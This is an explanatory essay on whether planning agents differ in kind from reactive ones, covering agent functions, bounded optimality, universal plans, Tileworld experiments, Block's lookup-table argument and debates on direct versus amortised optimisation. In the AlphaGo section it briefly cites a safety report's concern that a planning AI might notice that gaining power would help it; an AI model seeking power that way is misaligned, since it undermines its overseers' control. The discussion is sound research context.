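# Whether planning agents differ in kind from reactive agents

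## Agents, policies, world models and plans

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and wasps are all agents in this sense. Researchers have long sorted agents by how they choose their actions. A planning agent works out the consequences of the actions open to it and picks one whose consequences score well, as a chess program does when it examines millions of continuations before each move. A reactive agent responds to its situation from rules or learned habits, without working out consequences at the time, as a driver does when braking the moment red lights come on ahead.

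Textbooks routinely distinguish planning agents from reactive ones. But any agent can be described by a rule that connects what it has observed with what it does next, and the same rule can describe both a planning agent and a reactive one. People disagree about whether this description leaves out anything important. The disagreement is hard to follow without fixed definitions, partly because the field uses some of its central terms, especially "reactive", in several senses.

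### Agent functions and agent programs

The basic pair of terms comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used textbook. The *agent function* is the complete map from every possible history of observations to an action. If o₁, o₂, …, oₜ are the observations up to the present moment, the agent function f gives the next action:

aₜ = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

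For an agent that acts partly at random, f instead gives a probability for each action. The *agent program* is the computation that produces the agent's actions on a particular machine. It is a physical process with a running time and a memory, whereas the function is a mathematical object that describes the agent from outside.

Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, either of which may be dirty. The cleaner senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can suck, move left or move right. One possible agent function is "if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square". One program for this function records everything the cleaner has sensed so far and looks up the action in a table with an entry for every possible sequence of observations. Since there are four possible observations at each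 moment, a table for a lifetime of ten observations needs 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 entries. Another program produces the same actions with three if-then lines that use only the latest observation.

Engineers and schoolchildren similarly used to look up square roots in printed tables, until pocket calculators replaced the tables with a few lines of code for Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Both methods give the same answers to the precision of the table.

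On a given machine, a program determines the agent function, but many programs can produce the same function. For example, adding a pointless calculation to a program makes a new program with the same function. However, timing can also affect the function. One of Russell and Norvig's exercises asks whether doubling the machine's speed, with the program unchanged, alters the agent function. It can, because in an environment that keeps changing, such as a road, an agent that has not yet decided has in effect decided to do nothing. Two programs that would eventually reach the same answers may therefore have different agent functions if one of them is too slow to act in time.

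### States, values, models and plans

The *state* of an environment is its condition at a given moment, described in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent's sensors, which may be all of it or very little. The *history* is the record of observations so far, often including the agent's own actions. A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state or history. An agent function is thus a policy in the broadest sense, one that may depend on everything the agent has observed.

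To compare policies one needs a measure of success. The usual one is *reward*, a number that arrives after every step. The agent's score from some moment on is the discounted sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state under a policy, v_π(s), is the average G that an agent would collect if it started in state s and followed π from then on. A value is therefore a forecast about the future. But an agent may hold its values in a table or a neural network and read them off without simulating anything, so the mere presence of a forecast does not settle whether an agent plans.

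A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can be a set of written rules, a physics simulator or a trained network. Running the model forward through a sequence of actions produces a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of future states. *Planning* usually means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. *Decision-time planning* is planning that the agent does after it encounters its current situation and before it acts. A designer can also run the model beforehand, use the simulated experience to improve a policy or a table of values, and deploy an agent that only applies the result.

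In ordinary speech, a *plan* is a list of steps. Such a list is enough when the world behaves exactly as the model predicts, but otherwise it soon goes wrong. In another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth conclude that an agent facing uncertainty "should plan to react", meaning that its plan should provide a suitable response to each thing it may go on to observe. Such a plan is already a policy. Planning and reacting therefore need not be alternatives, since planning can produce the reactions.

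### Four meanings of "reactive"

The literature uses "reactive" in at least four senses. It can mean that an agent has no memory of past observations, has no world model, does little computation per decision, or had its responses fixed before deployment.

*Agent Types* (Blair, 2018), a set of lecture slides, defines a reactive agent as one that chooses its actions based on what it currently perceives and has no memory. Russell and Norvig call this a "simple reflex agent". They also describe a "model-based reflex agent", which keeps an internal record of parts of the world it cannot currently see, updates that record with a model of how the world changes, and picks its action by matching the record against a list of condition-action rules. They therefore count an agent with both a memory and a world model as a reflex agent, whereas Blair's definition would not count it as reactive because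 it has a memory.

Accounts of the sphex wasp show how easily the meanings are confused. A female sphex drags a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. Blair uses a similar wasp, whose prey is a grasshopper, to illustrate a lack of memory. Russell and Norvig use the sphex to illustrate an inability to learn that an inborn routine is failing. These are separate defects, because a creature could remember every intervention and still be unable to change its routine.

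The automated taxi in *Intelligent Agents* is reactive in one sense but not in another. One of its rules is to brake when the car in front brakes. On some older cars, the program cannot tell brake lights from tail lights in a single camera image, so it also keeps the previous image and checks whether two red lights at the edges of the vehicle have come on together. Because of this short memory, the taxi is not reactive on Blair's definition. It is still reactive in the sense that it applies a rule stored in advance, which takes only a few operations, and does not compute what would happen if it failed to brake.

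Computation before deployment is also distinct from computation per decision, and can be far greater. Blair mentions a simulated hockey player whose policy took several days to compute, by a process modelled on evolution, and then ran in real time.

The most useful core meaning of "reactive" for a comparison with planning is that the agent does little computation per decision. It selects its actions from stored or learned responses. Reactive agents in this sense may or may not have a memory or a world model.

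### A corridor of five squares

One example is an agent in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end and a feeder on square 5 that never runs out. The agent always knows which square it is on. At every step it moves left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays put. It gets one unit of food for each step that ends on square 5.

One agent program is a table with five entries, each pairing a square with an action. Another replaces the table with a world model (left lowers the square's number by one, right raises it by one, and walls block movement) and the position of the feeder. Before each move, it simulates all 2⁴ = 16 sequences of four steps, adds up the food in each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. From square 3, for instance, the agent can eat at most once if it starts left (2, 3, 4, 5) but three times if it starts right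 (4, 5, 5, 5).

| Square | Entry in the stored table | Most food in four steps, starting left | Most food in four steps, starting right | Choice of the simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | right | 0 | 2 | right |
| 3 | right | 1 | 3 | right |
| 4 | right | 2 | 4 | right |
| 5 | right | 3 | 4 | right |

The two programs agree on every square, and so, provided the corridor waits while they compute, they have the same agent function. An observer who watched only their moves, for as long as they liked, would find no difference. (A third program, which outputs "right" without looking at anything, would also pass.)

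Internally, the programs have little in common. The table-reader stores five actions and performs one lookup per move. The simulating program stores a model and a goal, and needs memory for the current sequence and the best total so far. It calls its model 64 times per move, four times for each of the 16 sequences. A tree search, which computes shared beginnings only once, would need only 30 calls. From square 1, the simulating program computes a future in which it reaches square 5 and several in which it doesn't. The table-reader on square 1 retrieves the word "right", and no step in its computation represents square 5 or the option of going left.

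Neither program records where it has been, so if "reactive" meant only "without memory", the simulating program would count as reactive too.

### When the present state is enough

Both programs can ignore the past because the corridor is a small *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for decisions in sequence. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

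For such processes there is a general result. Suppose that the states and actions are finite in number, that the agent observes the state in full, and that the score is the discounted sum of rewards given above. Then there is an optimal policy π* that looks only at the current state. For every state s and every other policy π, including those that consult the entire history,

v_π*(s) ≥ v_π(s)

This policy need not randomise either, since one fixed action per state is enough. The idea is that the state already contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, so two agents that reach the same state by different routes face the same problem from there on. The result guarantees that the policy exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it would fit in a machine's memory.

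If only the first T steps count, the best action can depend on how many are left. Suppose square 1 of the corridor holds a crumb worth much less than the food at the feeder. An agent on square 2 with many steps left should go right, toward the feeder. With only two steps left, it cannot reach the feeder and should go left for the crumb. The policy must therefore depend on the number of steps left as well as the agent's position.

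A fixed rule without memory does worse when part of the state is hidden. Russell and Norvig take away the vacuum cleaner's location sensor, so that it can observe only "dirty" or "clean". The rule must then choose the same action every time it observes "clean". If that action is "left", a cleaner that starts on a clean square A pushes against the wall forever; if it is "right", the same happens on square B. The rule fails because two states that require different actions produce the same observation. Choosing at random between left and right gets the cleaner to the other square in two steps on average. A cleaner that remembers its last move does better because it can go left once and then right, which takes it to the other square in at most two steps from either start.

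In such environments, Poole and Mackworth write, an agent has to rely on both what it remembers and what it observes. The best policy is then generally a rule that maps the agent's history, or a summary of it such as a probability for each possible state of the world, to an action. This rule is still a policy, and the definition of an agent function still covers it because an agent function takes whole histories as input.

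It remains open how much such a description leaves out. Russell and Norvig introduce the agent function as a description of everything an agent does, then call decisions that consider the future "fundamentally different" from condition-action rules. Blair lists a few rules for a game in which an agent hunts for gold in a monster's cave (grab if something glitters, shoot if something smells, otherwise move at random) and remarks that an agent running them may seem to plan ahead. The slide is headed "Faking it", which implies that there is such a thing as real planning. In the corridor, the table and the simulating program make the same move on every square. The question is whether the program is nonetheless a different kind of agent, or the same agent computed more laboriously.

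## The view that planning is only a way of computing a policy

On one view, the two corridor programs are the same agent. Its supporters treat "planner" as a description of an agent's program, much as "written in Python" describes a program but not what it does. The remaining question is when it is more efficient to store an action in advance and when to work it out on the spot.

### The argument in steps

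The case for the view rests on three premises:

1. Every agent realises an agent function, whatever goes on inside it.
2. A planner does so too. Once its world model, its goal and its search budget are fixed, its observations determine what it does.
3. A program that predicts and evaluates nothing could realise the same function, if only by storing the planner's choices in a table.

If all three are true, there is no agent function that only planners can implement. The word "planner" then classifies agents by their programs, and an agent that plans can behave exactly like one that doesn't.

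The first premise holds even for an agent that is still thinking when the next observation arrives, if "no action yet" counts as one of the outputs, as it does in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They add that an action need not be a response to the latest observation, since a slow agent may still be working on a much earlier one. A slow planner therefore has an agent function too, though probably a worse one than a fast planner has.

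The second premise also holds in two more complicated cases. A planner that samples its rollouts at random has a function that gives probabilities of actions instead of single actions. A planner that improves its world model with experience also has a function, because its experience is part of its history, and the same history from the same starting point leads to the same model (or the same distribution over models).

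The third premise is the weakest in practice, because the table generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so nobody could build it for most planners of interest. But the argument only requires the table to be possible in principle, and it is, as long as the agent has a finite lifetime and finitely many possible observations. If the table would respond sooner than the planner, its answers can be delayed to match.

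Planning can be real and useful even if this conclusion is true. The corridor program simulates 16 sequences before each move, and someone reading its code could see that.

### A planner that receives a new goal

A change of goal is a natural counterexample, because it seems to show that the two programs were never equivalent. If the feeder moves from square 5 to square 1, the five-entry table keeps sending its agent right, while the simulating program turns its agent around as soon as it receives the new position.

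The usual answer is that the announcement is an observation. Suppose a lamp in the corridor shines green while the feeder is on square 5 and red while it is on square 1. An observation is now one of ten combinations of square and colour. The planner's function gives "right" for the five with green and "left" for the five with red, and a table with ten entries gives the same actions. If the lamp only flashes once, when the feeder moves, the table-reader also needs one bit of memory to record the latest flash. The announcement does not change the planner's map from histories to actions in either case, because the map already had inputs that the first comparison did not use.

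The same reasoning covers goals that nobody foresaw. If a planner accepts any goal its user can type, its function covers all of those goals, including the many that no one will ever type. Its flexibility consists in responding suitably to a very wide range of goals, which is a fact about its function. A program that had the same function but did no planning would be just as flexible.

This answer doesn't cover every change of goal, however. An engineer could stop the machine and overwrite the goal in its memory without any sensor registering the change. A defender of the view has to say that the engineer has made a new program with a new function. That is consistent, but making the new program requires changing one number in the planner (the feeder's position), compared with five entries in the original table. The two programs differ in how easily someone can redirect them, and the function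 they share doesn't show that difference.

### Plans worked out in advance

Nils Nilsson, who helped to design the early planning system STRIPS, gives an engineer's version of the view in *Agents That Plan*, a textbook chapter. He observes that a reactive agent's action function does very little computation because something else has already selected the actions: the designer, learning, evolution, or some mixture. The agent may store them as a table, as if-then rules or as a logic circuit. Nilsson places all of these toward the "space" end of the space-time trade-off. A program can often save time by keeping answers in memory, or save memory by computing each answer when needed. He describes reactive designs as "compilations of the designer's knowledge". Compiling a program means translating it once, before it runs, so that the computer need not translate it during the run.

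On this account, the entry "right" for square 3 is the stored result of reasoning that someone did earlier. This fits a hand-built robot better than an evolved insect, because evolution selects responses without anyone reasoning about them. But the tradeoff between memory and computation applies to both.

Marcel Schoppers turned the idea into a method for robots in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987). The planners of the time took a starting state and a goal and produced a sequence of steps. The planner he described took only a goal and produced a reaction for each situation it anticipated. He called the result a universal plan and suggested thinking of it as a compact representation of every classical plan. Which part the robot carries out depends on how the environment behaves. The planning was done before the robot acted, and the robot itself was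 reactive.

Matthew Ginsberg attacked the method two years later in *Universal Planning* (1989), in terms that support the view that planning is only a way of computing a policy. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions the agent can execute immediately. By this definition, an agent that calls a planner in every situation also has a universal plan, provided that its situation determines what it does. Ginsberg asked whether to give a robot an explicit description of the entire function or a method, such as "invoke the planner", that computes the action for the current situation. He thought the explicit description impractical.

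Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) answered in the same terms. Schoppers called the stored reactions a cache, a store of results kept to avoid recomputing them. He rejected both extremes of the trade-off and defended using somewhat more memory. The two men disagreed about computing resources, and neither needed to claim that a planner's function was special.

Ginsberg illustrated his concern with an example in which someone is trying to stack two blocks at a certain spot while a baby keeps moving the first block away. A simple set of reactions would send the builder back for the first block every time. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks together, putting the second block down first, or locking the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that precomputing a response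 to every situation is impractical, although he did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely ones.

The example doesn't refute the argument from the agent function, because locking the baby in the bathroom is also an output of a function, for a particular and rather unusual history. But it does show that the third premise depends heavily on the words "in principle", since whoever fills in the table must either foresee such histories or run a planner on them beforehand.

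Designers can also mix the two methods. Ginsberg discusses a proposal by Nilsson in which one of the actions in the table is "plan". The robot looks up its situation, usually finds an action, and otherwise starts a planner. Ginsberg objected that the table then only stores plans the robot already has, and that the harder problem is what to do when no stored plan applies. But the mixture is unproblematic as a description of an agent, because the agent still has one agent function, which it computes partly by retrieval and partly by search.

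### The best program for a given machine

If planning is one way among others to compute actions, a designer needs a way to decide when to use it. Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard called *bounded optimality*. They start from what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all".

Under the older ideal of perfect rationality, an agent has the agent function with the highest expected score in its environments. This function is defined without regard to the machine, and usually no program on a real machine can produce it. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a set, Feasible(M), of the agent functions that some program can realise on machine M. This set is much smaller than the set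 of computable functions, because the program must produce its answers on time rather than just eventually.

They then look for the best program that the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here L_M is the set of programs that can run on M, and **E** is a set of possible environments, each with a probability p(E). "Argmax" means the program for which V is largest. The value V is an average score:

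V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Agent(l, M) is the agent function that program l implements when it runs on M. "Effects" is the sequence of states that this function produces in environment E, and U is the designer's score for that sequence. The formula weights each score by the probability of its environment and sums the results.

In the formula, the program l affects its own value only through Agent(l, M), the agent function it produces on M, so deliberation does not itself raise or lower the value. If a table-reader and a planner have the same agent function on M, they have the same value, and if one is bounded-optimal, so is the other.

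Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that can choose among a few decision procedures. They describe each procedure only by its running time and its quality, which is the average reward for taking the action it recommends. One procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If the agent knows its deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 4 seconds available, that is the 2-second procedure, and with 8 seconds it is the 7-second one.

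The answer changes if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best advice it has so far. The 7-second procedure finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the agent has only the first result half the time, when the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7, and both results 30% of the time, when it falls after second 7. The 5-second procedure alone also scores 0.25, and no sequence of the three procedures scores higher.

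Russell and Subramanian's main application is a machine that sorts letters by postal code, using neural networks of different sizes as its procedures. Since the theory treats the procedures as black boxes, the arithmetic would be the same if the 2-second procedure were a table lookup and the 7-second one a tree search. Whether the best program deliberates would then depend on the deadline. The definition doesn't include a general method for finding the best program, and they prove their results only for very simple agents.

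### Plans as savers of deliberation

In all of this, planning is the option that takes more computation. The philosopher Michael Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that having plans can also reduce how much thinking an agent has to do. They treat a plan as something the agent has adopted and is committed to, not a recipe it merely knows. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best course of action afresh at every instant, but a real agent takes time to deliberate, and meanwhile the world may change in ways that undermine its assumptions.

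Adopted plans help in two ways. They pose specific problems, so someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to choose whether to get it from the library or a bookshop. They also rule out options, so someone who intends to be at a meeting need not consider anything that would make her miss it.

In the proposed design, one component looks for ways to fill in the agent's unfinished plans, and another suggests new options when the environment changes. A *compatibility filter* then discards options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent weighs only the remaining options against one another. The filter must take much less computation than the weighing, or it would save nothing. Because circumstances change, the design also includes an *override*, a set of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway and reopens its plan. Bratman and colleagues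 call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override and *bold* when it does not.

They illustrate this with an imaginary robot called Rosie, who repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display and brings a replacement tube. In one scenario, she finds that someone has turned the contrast off, so she reconsiders and turns it up. Her caution is worthwhile because it saves an expensive tube. In another, she finds that the old tube is repairable and weighs repair against replacement at length. Repair is slightly better, but she would have done better overall to fit the new tube and go on to her next job. In a third, there is a slightly better spare tube on site, but Rosie fits the one she brought without considering the spare. If comparing the tubes would have kept her from important work, her boldness is worthwhile, even though she has used the inferior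 tube. A designer cannot remove both kinds of mistake, because an override that prevents more pointless deliberation will also make the robot miss more good opportunities.

This account supports the view that plans are useful because they reduce computation, but it also shows that reducing computation in this way affects what the agent does. Rosie fits the inferior tube because she had already decided to, and a robot with the same beliefs and desires but no prior decision might have chosen the other one. The agent function can represent this, since her decision resulted from earlier observations. Still, a designer who removed the commitment from Rosie's program would probably get a different agent function. Bratman and colleagues describe a rational agent as committed to doing what she plans, and they call that commitment quite complex. They do not say that plans are only labour-saving devices.

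### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented a simulated world they had built to test such ideas. An agent moves tiles around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points for each hole it fills with them. Objects appear and disappear while it works, at rates the experimenter sets. Thinking takes time, so a hole may vanish while the agent is deciding whether to fill it.

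*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments covered several types of environment and showed that commitment could be an effective strategy. But agents in the early Tileworld had little to deliberate about, because every task was to fill a hole, and a given hole was worth the same however the agent filled it.

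Pollack therefore ran a richer version of the test in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned more points. The agent also had to replenish its fuel, which it burned faster the more tiles it carried, and it could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes. Pollack varied the agent's commitment over 14 levels and the world's rate of change over 11, and ran 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent interrupted itself to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

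More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent could sometimes complete every task, and in the fastest, both agents did very badly. Between these extremes, the advantage rose with the rate of change, peaked and then fell, but never became negative. Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no gain.

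She explains this by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so it benefits from ignoring more of them. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more each time it ignores a good opportunity.

The gains were not enormous, and they came from a deliberately artificial world that Pollack, one of the strategy's three inventors, had helped to create. More importantly, every agent in the experiment planned. Pollack varied how often they reconsidered their plans and did not include a purely reactive agent. Her results therefore support the claim that the best amount of deliberation depends on the environment, as one would expect from bounded optimality, but they don't show that a designer could remove planning altogether without loss.

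### Whether the argument is about planning at all

The chief objection to the argument from the agent function is that it would make the difference between any two programs trivial whenever they compute the same function. Two sorting methods produce the same sorted list, but computer scientists still regard them as different methods, and one may be thousands of times faster on long lists. If shared outputs don't make that difference trivial, it is hard to see why they should make the difference between planning and reacting trivial.

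The objection is right about the general principle but slightly overstates how empty the argument is, because some features of a program can be inferred from its function. For example, if an agent's action depends on something it observed an hour ago and can no longer observe, the agent must have memory. Planning cannot be inferred in this way if storage is unlimited, since a table can always replace the planner. But a real machine with a fast processor and little memory may be able to produce a certain function only by search. In that case, the function belongs to Feasible(M) only because a planner can compute it.

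The best reply to the objection is that competence at reaching goals is a property of the agent's function. Russell and Subramanian define value for agent functions first, then assign each program the value of the function it produces. People usually care whether an agent plans because they expect a planner to succeed where a reactive agent would fail. But success comes from the agent's actions, so a reactive program with the planner's function would succeed in the same cases.

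Planning also does not guarantee success. Suppose the corridor program looked only two steps ahead and went left whenever its options tied. From square 1, its simulations would reach square 3 at most, so every option would score zero and it would push against the left wall forever. It would still be planning, but it would do worse than the five-entry table.

This reply seems correct but incomplete. Someone who knew an agent's whole function, and cared only about what the agent would achieve with its present hardware, would not need to know that it plans. However, nobody has tested a complex agent on every possible history, so knowing its program can still help to predict what it will do in untested cases.

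The qualification about present hardware also matters. Suppose a planner that searches until its deadline happens to choose the same actions as a table on today's machine. On a machine ten times faster, the planner can search further in the same time and may choose better actions, while the table-reader will only retrieve the same entries sooner. Ginsberg suggested that the ability to improve performance by using more mental resources might be a reasonable way to distinguish cognitive from noncognitive behaviour. A defender of the view can answer that each program still has just one agent function on each machine, and that its competence on that machine depends only on that function. But the function on today's machine does not determine the function on a faster one, so predicting the latter requires knowing which program is running.

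## The view that planners are a separate kind of agent

People who think planners are a separate kind of agent usually accept that a large enough lookup table could reproduce a planner's behaviour. They argue that the two still differ in kind because only the planner works out where its moves lead. They disagree about what separates a planner from other agents, and have proposed at least four criteria, which are easy to confuse.

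### A machine that looks up its half of a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used a giant table to argue against judging minds by behaviour alone. He defended what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one is intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant capable of thought or reason at all, rather than clever.

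In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's target was a refined version that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He describes a machine that has this capacity. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. An enormous team of programmers records every conversation in which the second party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

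The machine would respond sensibly for an hour to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The man plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block's argument doesn't depend on the programmers' cleverness, though. He says an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

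Supporters of the argument from the agent function rely on the same kind of table. Block's conclusion is compatible with theirs, because one can hold both that an agent's competence depends only on its function and that whether it reasons depends on its program.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by arguing that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He considers an estimate that allows 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

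The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system must respond sensibly and also avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources required. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it places a condition on internal processing. He also thinks the amendment is ambiguous. If postponing the explosion is enough, a smaller version of his machine might pass, perhaps one limited to the 850 words of Basic English. If a system must avoid it altogether, human brains might fail.

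Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. This would save the behavioural definition, but it requires some difference in behaviour between the machine and an intelligent speaker. One candidate is that the machine runs out of conversation after an hour. Block replies that people run out too, since no human could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years.

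Even if Block is right, his argument only rules out one sort of processing. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their mental mechanisms were quite different from ours. But he doesn't think that every elaborate computation is enough for intelligence. He imagines a computer that reproduces a philosopher's behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body, and he suspects that it would not be doing philosophy. His argument distinguishes a reasoner from a lookup table, but it doesn't settle how to classify a trained neural network, which computes its answers without obviously reasoning about them.

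### Time to think

Ben Garfinkel proposed a criterion that does apply to networks. He was one of the outside reviewers whose comments on a draft report by Carlsmith were published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021). In the draft, planning mattered because a system that predicts consequences might notice that gaining power would help it. Garfinkel wanted a clearer account of planning's role, and in the online discussion that followed, he compared two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

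The full version combines neural networks with a tree search that simulates the consequences of different moves. Without the search, a network takes in the board position and returns a move, or a probability for each move. Garfinkel thought that with enough training, the network alone could play as well as a person. But he would still say it lacked something people have when they imagine how a game might continue.

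Garfinkel distinguished planners from reactive agents by whether they can improve a decision by thinking for longer, with their learned parameters unchanged. A chess player may see an obvious move, keep imagining continuations, and settle on a better one without having learned anything from further games. The full AlphaGo system can do the same when its operators let it search for longer, but its network alone returns the same move however long they wait.

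Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, suggested that the network might be planning internally. He expected that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would simulate possible moves because the simplest circuit that scored highly would do so. Garfinkel disagreed, although he could not rule out that a single forward pass did something like a tree search. A network's layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on earlier ones. He thought that eight layers, the number he used for AlphaGo, were far too few for meaningful planning.

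Kokotajlo accepted this limit for eight layers. He pointed out that people ponder for seconds or minutes, at something like 100 sequential steps per second, so ten seconds of thought would involve about 1,000 steps. But a designer can loosen the limit by running the same layers repeatedly, as another participant observed, and researchers have since found networks that play better when they get extra passes before moving. A layer can also do many calculations in parallel, so even a shallow network might compare several moves at once, though it could not follow any of them very far.

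Garfinkel allowed that a very deep network might plan in a looser sense. Carlsmith used such a definition, which requires only that something like a simulation help determine the output. The two could therefore agree about everything AlphaGo's network computes and still disagree about whether it plans. Kokotajlo asked why it should matter that an agent can improve without learning. Carlsmith's partial answer was that a system is more worrying if someone can make it more capable by turning up a single setting, such as search depth.

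### Direct and amortised optimisation

The two versions of AlphaGo also do their work at different times. The network's training adjusted it before the game, whereas the search looks for a good move during it. Beren Millidge generalises this difference in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote as part of his work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Direct optimisation* looks for a good answer to the case at hand:

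a*(x) = argmin C(a, x), over all available answers a

Here x is the case, such as a board position, and C(a, x) is the cost of giving answer a in that case. "Argmin" means the answer for which the cost is smallest. *Amortised optimisation* instead starts from a dataset D of cases paired with good answers and fits a function f to them by adjusting its parameters φ:

φ* = argmin E[L(a*, f_φ(x))], averaged over the pairs (x, a*) in D

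The loss L measures how far the function's answer is from the recorded one. After training, the agent responds to a new case by computing f_φ*(x), which takes one forward pass if f is a neural network.

Millidge's own formula for direct optimisation comes from Bayesian statistics, where the answer is a set of parameters θ that describes what to believe given the data x:

θ* = argmin KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

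KL measures how much one probability distribution, q, differs from another, p. A commenter objected that planners choose actions rather than parameters, and suggested a plain minimum over actions, as in the first formula above. This change does not affect the contrast between the direct and amortised methods. In the corridor, the direct method compares the 16 sequences of moves when the agent arrives at a square. The amortised method collects pairs such as (3, right) in advance and trains a network on them.

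The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. If training costs T, one search costs s and one forward pass costs p, then N decisions cost N·s by search and T + N·p by the trained network. The network is cheaper overall once

N > T / (s − p)

Suppose that training the network takes as much computation as a million forward passes and a search takes as much as 101. Using the network instead of searching saves 100 passes per decision, so after 10,000 decisions it has saved as much computation as its training took.

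The two methods also need different amounts of data. Millidge notes that a chess program that uses tree search can play very well given only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortised one would have to see millions of games. Examples of good answers can be hard to get. People can label photographs correctly, but an agent that learns by trial and error usually has no record of the best action and has to rely on substitutes, such as its own estimates of value. Search also has difficulties, especially when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large part, or when much of the state is hidden.

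With unlimited computing power, the two methods can give different results, because direct optimisation converges on the best action under its objective, while amortised optimisation converges on the best fit to its training distribution. That fit is only as good as the answers in the distribution. If the corridor data came from an agent that went left half the time, a perfectly fitted network would also go left half the time, whereas the simulating program would go right. Millidge's example is a language model trained to imitate the internet text of 2022 and then asked for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make advanced AI safe. Since the data contains no such book, a better fit will only make the model better at producing what people in 2022 would have written under that title.

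This is good evidence that amortised optimisation is more than a way to do direct optimisation with less computation. But the contrast depends on holding the dataset fixed. If the data contains the best answer to every case, both methods converge on the same policy. A commenter pointed out that a designer with unlimited computing power would normally use it to give a trial-and-error learner more experience. As long as the learner explored widely enough, its data would eventually include the solutions a direct optimiser would find.

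Other commenters challenged the idea that one can recognise a direct optimiser by its architecture. Millidge had argued that a network would have difficulty running a powerful direct optimiser within a fixed-length forward pass that has no loops or branching. He was uncertain, and added that such an optimiser might form across several passes when a language model reads its own earlier output. One critic replied that people expect visible iteration because they are used to algorithms that search a graph step by step, and that nobody really knows what architecture direct optimisation requires.

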